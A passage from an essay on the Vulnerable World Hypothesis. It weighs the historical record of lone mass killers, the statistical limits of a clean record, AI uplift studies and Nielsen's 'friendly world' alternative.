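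Kelly's claim is too strong, since nobody could crash an airliner in 1812. But the record since the 1990s fits it better than one might expect. In 1995, one man with some help killed 168 people in the Oklahoma City bombing. In 2003, an arsonist killed 192 on the subway in Daegu, South Korea, using an ancient method. Lubitz killed 149 in 2015. Three cases can't establish a trend, but they don't suggest that lone killers are becoming ten times as deadly every decade.

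A flat record is still weak evidence against a black ball, because one discovery can end the trend. The most powerful bomb any air force had dropped before August 1945 was equivalent to less than ten tons of TNT, and the Hiroshima bomb was equivalent to 15,000. Extending the earlier trend would not have predicted that jump.

A clean record so far is weak evidence that future draws from the urn will be safe. If people have drawn n balls and none was black, the standard 95 per cent upper bound on the share of black balls is about 3/n. The record is therefore compatible with an average of three black balls in the next n draws, as well as with none. Even this bound assumes that future inventions will resemble past ones. Survivorship bias is a lesser concern, because a disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave plenty of people to record it.

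Since 2025, AI developers and outside researchers have started to produce something closer to the data Hanson wanted, by comparing how much successive models help with the same kind of work. The help has been growing for expert teams, but the laboratory trial found no significant benefit for novices, and these comparisons measure capability, not harm. Hanson's objection is still a good one about what small groups have actually done, but it is a worse guide to what they might be able to do in five years.

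His warning that extreme cases make bad policy doesn't depend on the data. He cites the policy world's poor response to extreme nanotechnology scenarios as a case worth studying. The warning applies especially to easy nukes, because a government that planned for a threat with all five features might build a surveillance system when it needed vaccines and patches.

### A friendly world?

Bostrom and Nielsen both leave open whether the world is vulnerable. Nielsen wanted his Friendly World Hypothesis to be a position somebody might actually hold, so he did not define it as the simple denial of Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis. Someone who thought there was a 10 per cent chance of a black ball would accept neither hypothesis. They would have good reason to pay for clean air and early detection, which are useful anyway, but much less reason to make everybody wear a camera.

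Nielsen writes that for most of his life he believed in a friendly world without thinking much about it. He thought science was good on balance and wanted people to pursue it aggressively, limiting only obviously harmful applications such as leaded petrol. That made sense when it was very difficult to cause even medium-sized destruction. After the last hundred years of physics and biology, he is less sure that this rule should apply forever, but he has no replacement that would keep most of the benefits of open science.

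When he asked people whether cheap and simple recipes for catastrophe were possible, he expected an instinctive yes or no. Many gave one, but others didn't want to discuss it. He thinks those people are in effect choosing the friendly world without arguing for it. He also suspects that people's answers depend heavily on their training. Physicists and chemists have seen simple rules produce astonishing results, from superfluids to chain reactions, while an economist may not have.

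More research might not settle the question safely. Finding an easy way to destroy civilization would refute the Friendly World Hypothesis, but no number of harmless inventions could prove it. Nielsen admits the puzzle tempts him as a scientist, but he thinks scientists should resist trying to solve it.
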